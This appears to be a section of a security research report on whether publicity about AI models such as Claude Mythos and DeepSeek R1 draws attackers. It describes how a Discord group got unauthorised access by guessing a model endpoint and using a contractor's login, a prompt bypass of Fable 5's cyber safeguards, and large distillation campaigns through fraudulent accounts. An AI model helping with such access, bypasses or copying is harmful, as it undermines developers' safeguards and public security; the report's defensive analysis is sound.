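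These studies mostly compare well-known companies or machines with obscure ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are already famous, so another announcement raises their visibility much less than a first news story raises a start-up's. Any effect of publicity is probably larger for a little-known company that trains a surprisingly good model, or for a supplier newly revealed to be hosting a famous one. The trade-secrets study is consistent with this, since the link there was strongest for young and small companies.

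This evidence is most relevant to criminals and opportunists, and we can learn very little about states from it. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks that Kamiya and colleagues counted exposed financial information, such as card or social security numbers, so most of the attackers probably wanted money. Arora and colleagues say that honeypots give no insight into attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Publicity should affect criminals and opportunists more than other attackers if they weigh expected gains against effort and risk.

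There are also too few AI companies to repeat this kind of study on thefts of weights. If ten companies hold frontier models and each has the average risk in Kamiya and colleagues' data, 0.47% a year, there would be about one theft every 21 years. If publicity tripled the risk, there would be about one every seven years, and researchers would still need decades to collect enough cases to detect the difference. The real risk may be much higher, but researchers would miss some thefts. Even the 40 companies that discovered a breach, and for which the dates are known, took 47 days on average to discover it.

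Attempted thefts are more common than successful ones and would give researchers more data, but the companies hold most of it. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether news coverage or AI announcements lead to more attacks.

AI companies could use decoys to test part of the claim that publicity draws attackers. Before announcing a model, a company could set up identical fake model servers, label half with the new model's name and half with an older model's name, and compare how attacks on each group changed after the announcement. It would need several dozen servers because attacks on identical machines vary so much. The results would show whether the announcement drew people who search the internet for such servers, but probably not whether it drew a state, which could recruit an employee instead.

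## What attackers did after AI models were announced

Three episodes have dates precise enough to compare publicity about AI models with what attackers did next: the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, the week in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous, and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic has tracked through several of its own releases. Hostile interest followed the publicity each time, in two cases within a day. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to copy the weights of a closed model in any of the three episodes.

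### How Claude Mythos became public

The public first heard of Mythos by accident, after two security researchers separately found a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a data store anyone could search. The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The table lists what happened after that, how good the evidence is, and how each event related to the weights.

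| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | *Fortune* reports the draft announcement | Anthropic confirmed the leak | Not exposed, according to Anthropic |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected organisations | Anthropic's own statement | Not released |
| 7 April | A small group starts using the model without permission | One unnamed person, with screenshots and a live demonstration | No sign that the group reached them |
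| 12 June | The US government restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The restrictions are certain, but the suspected Chinese access behind them rests on one unnamed source | No report mentions them |
| September | China's state security minister names Mythos as a threat | The minister's published article | No mention of trying to get them |

The publicity from the March leak was almost entirely about what Mythos could do. The system behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files open, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Anthropic said the files had nothing to do with its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. If so, a would-be thief could learn from them that Mythos was powerful, but not where it ran or how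 Anthropic protected it.

A few days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Customers use the tool to work with the company's models, and it contains no weights. The code could help someone look for flaws in the tool, but it gave nobody a new reason to want Mythos.

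For the 12 days between the first leak and the launch, anyone could read how good Mythos was at hacking, but only a few early customers could use it. No attacks from those days have come to light, but this is only weak evidence that publicity alone is not enough to draw them. Most attempts never become public, and a serious theft could take months to prepare.

*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) cites reporting that Anthropic had warned US officials about the model at least a month before the launch. A foreign intelligence service with a good source in Washington could therefore have known about Mythos without the leak, and before *Fortune* did.

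Claude Mythos Preview became better known and more widely available on 7 April. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud began offering the model to approved customers the same day. Attackers' later actions could therefore have been a response to the publicity or to the new access.

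### The group that guessed the address

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search public websites for details AI companies have left there.

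The group combined leaked information with one member's legitimate access. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg at length, they guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers, had revealed that format. The member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company.

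The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nothing suggests that the users could open the model's weights. The access was probably part of the April incident involving data-labelling contractors, in which nobody took any weights.

Some commentators blamed the publicity. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, argued that by hyping Mythos as too dangerous to release, Anthropic had made it "an obvious target" for malicious actors and for hackers who just wanted a challenge. The timing seems to support this, but Hart doesn't identify anyone who would have left a less famous model alone.

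Bloomberg's source said the group could also use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models", which had received no comparable publicity. People who collect unreleased models would probably have tried Mythos too, even if Anthropic had announced it with little publicity. The publicity may have made them try harder or sooner, but nothing in the account shows that it did.

Leaked details and loose access explain the break-in much better. The Mercor breach gave the group more to base its guess at the address on, but even a correct guess would probably have been useless without the contractor's permission. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that this kind of failure was "entirely imaginable". The breach was also known before the launch, so Anthropic could have changed its addresses or checked who had permission to use the new model.

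Publicity may have helped the group simply by revealing the model's name. The group would have needed the name if it was part of the address, which Bloomberg's account doesn't specify. Both the March leak and the launch had made the name public. Even a statement that only describes capabilities can contain a small technical clue like this. A company could avoid this by giving its models random internal names.

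News coverage also biases the evidence. The public seems to have learned of the group's access to other unreleased models only from a detail in a story about Mythos. Anyone counting news reports would therefore find a new attack right after the announcement, even though the group had apparently already been accessing models that few journalists cared about. The group also told Bloomberg's reporter what it had done, whereas a spy would have kept quiet.

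Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies could not get access to Mythos if a few enthusiasts could. It's a fair question about access. The group tried to avoid detection by giving Mythos harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and a careful spy could have done the same. But the spy would have had only a login, which Anthropic could cancel, and would still have had to break into the systems that hold the weights.

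### The suspected Chinese access

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the underlying model, Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

The next day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to one person familiar with the matter. Semafor, the news site that published the story, could not say which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House came to suspect it. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access during their talks about the restrictions.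 Nobody has publicly confirmed the suspicion, but Anthropic's statement doesn't disprove it, since a government may not want to share intelligence with a company it is arguing with.

The better-documented reason for the restrictions is a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Amazon's researchers found prompts that made the model give out information about cyberattacks that it should have blocked, and Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that the administration acted because Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow.

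Nolan also attributes to Semafor a suspicion that the Chinese group had already used Amazon's method, but Semafor's updated story makes no such connection. The difference matters because tricking a public model into answering a forbidden question is misuse of a product, while using Mythos itself means getting into a restricted one, although neither requires the weights.

The restrictions also suggest that officials were worried about people using the models, because an order about who may use a service does nothing about a file that someone has already copied. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, DW reported, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Their removal doesn't show whether anyone had stolen the weights, because the controls would have made little difference if China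 already held them.

Even if the suspicion was correct, it would be hard to say how much publicity had to do with it. By June, dozens of organisations had access to Mythos, so a Chinese group looking for a stolen login or a careless contractor had far more places to try than in March. Mythos was also a very capable hacking model, which would have made it valuable to attackers even if Anthropic had never publicised it.

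### What the minister's article shows

In September, Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article for the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen called the models signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and warned of the risk to China's critical infrastructure. Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

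The article is good evidence that news of Mythos reached the top of an intelligence service that could try to steal it, but weak evidence that the service tried. Chen discussed the models as dangers to defend against, and also criticised American export controls and closed AI systems. Chen could have written the same article without any plan to steal a model, and such a plan would have given an intelligence chief little reason to name the model in a journal.

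Chen's choice of models is more informative, because the article included GPT-5.5-Cyber despite its quieter launch. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had updated the model to rival Mythos, with much less fanfare and little political reaction. Its inclusion in Chen's article suggests that a state that follows AI closely pays attention to what models can do, even when their makers say less about them.

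This evidence comes from only one article. OpenAI had also announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, so Chen's ministry may have learned about it from news coverage. A secret model would make a better comparison, but outsiders wouldn't know that it existed or whether China had noticed it.

### DeepSeek's sudden fame

DeepSeek's case is clearer because the company was little known outside the AI industry until it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within about a week, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January, DeepSeek said "large-scale malicious attacks" had forced it to limit new registrations. The company gave no figures and didn't say what kind of attacks they were.

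The attacks on DeepSeek were probably distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines send so many requests that real customers can't get through. XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, said it had seen such attacks on DeepSeek since early January and that they became much heavier at the end of the month. If the first attacks came before R1's release, the model's fame can't have caused them, though it could well explain the increase.

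The attackers had no need to steal R1, because DeepSeek had made the weights free to download on the day it announced the model. Fame could still draw these attackers, since disrupting a service gets attention only if many people use it. Thieves who want a secret file have a different motive, so we can't infer much about them from these attacks.

Real customers may also have caused some of the trouble. Millions of people tried to sign up within a few days, and a small company could struggle to distinguish their traffic from an attack. DeepSeek also had more reason than ever to watch its traffic closely that week. If XLab is right, the attacks did happen, but DeepSeek's statement can't show how much they increased.

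Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz did say that DeepSeek's prominence had led them to look for weaknesses. They examined its public systems that January and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz reported the problem and DeepSeek closed the database. Criminals who read the same headlines could have run the same searches and found this valuable data, but the database did not contain a model.

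### Distillers that follow new releases

The fastest recorded reaction to a release came from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, to train its own model on the answers. Anthropic released a new Claude model during this campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

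MiniMax clearly noticed the release, but it was already attacking Anthropic. Suppose it had been sending 200,000 requests a day to older models, then switched nearly half of them to the new one. Anthropic would see nearly 100,000 hostile requests a day to the new model, up from none, even though neither MiniMax's total requests nor the number of attackers had increased. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether MiniMax's total traffic rose.

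The release also gave MiniMax a new model to copy, which it could not have copied earlier no matter how much it had heard about it. To separate the effect of publicity from that of access, a company would have to announce a model some weeks before anyone could use it, or release one without an announcement, and compare the traffic.

Mythos comes close to such a test, because it was famous but closed to the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports distillation by seven Chinese companies since February. All of it targeted models that anyone could buy. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. These are the company's figures for five of the seven, with rough daily averages worked out from them:

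| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The most heavily publicized model had no known distillation, while attackers distilled less publicized ones through well over a hundred million exchanges. Access to a model matters far more to distillers than its fame. The finding is limited because Anthropic can report only what it detects, and a distiller would need many more answers than a single stolen login could safely provide. It also covers only distillation, so it doesn't contradict Semafor's source, who spoke of access in general.

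The figures can't show whether launches increase distillation, because Anthropic measured each company over a different period. In February, it attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The July figure, which covers only two weeks, is about 80 times as high. Some of that increase may be real. But by July, DeepSeek was also secretly passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic had improved its distillation-detection software, which alone could have sharply increased the number of exchanges it detected.

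The distillers' own plans also affected the timing. Zhipu targeted American models' hacking skills shortly before it released its GLM 5.3 model. Most of Xiaomi's activity began when a free trial of its own model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi had offered the trial to collect users' conversations, which it then replayed through Claude. Anthropic also matched MiniMax's campaign to that company's public product plans. A surge in the weeks after an American launch could therefore have more to do with a Chinese company's own deadline than with the launch.

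Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on China's access to advanced chips, so it has an interest in making their conduct look bad. But OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of similar efforts to copy its models in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, according to TechInformed.

### The figures companies don't publish

No AI company seems to have published a count of attempted break-ins before and after a launch. Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026, when Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both launched, but it presents selected cases and doesn't give weekly totals. DeepSeek gave no numbers.

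Companies could count the phishing emails sent to employees with access to the weights, failed logins to the systems around the weights, and visits to decoy files. To avoid revealing anything useful to an attacker, a company could set its average weekly count at 100 and publish only how far each week's count was above or below that average.

Attackers' conversations with AI models are another possible source of evidence, and Anthropic's report draws on many of them. One concerns a Russian espionage group that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers who read its executives' email in 2023. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies, think tanks and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was particularly interested in drone technology.

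Anthropic mentions no AI company among the group's targets. This is only weak evidence that the group was not prioritizing AI companies in the months around the Mythos launch, since Russian spies would have been very careless to plan an attack on Anthropic using Anthropic's own model.

### Which attackers respond to announcements

People who visibly respond to publicity or releases mostly want to use a model, copy its answers to train another, disrupt a popular service or find a flaw in it. Enthusiasts look for new models to try, those copying answers switch to the latest model they can access, and security researchers examine companies in the news. Most of them can act within hours because they need little preparation. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if publicity mainly sways attackers for whom an attack is barely worthwhile.

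States and organised thieves may respond too, but slowly and secretly. Chen's article shows that a state noticed Mythos, and Semafor's source suggests that a group linked to that state may have used it. Neither shows an attempt to steal its weights. A state operation that began in April 2026 might not have reached the weights by December, and if it had, the public would probably not know.

Interest in using a model is not evidence that anyone has tried to steal its weights. A person with a working login has less reason to steal them, since they would be harder to get and expensive to run. The Discord group wanted to play with new models, and it could already do that through Anthropic's servers. Unauthorised access could still be a first step towards theft if it gave an intruder a foothold in a supplier's network.

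Anthropic has warned that shutting out unauthorised users might push some of them towards stealing a model's weights. Zhipu's behaviour is one of the few pieces of public evidence about what such users do instead. When Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.
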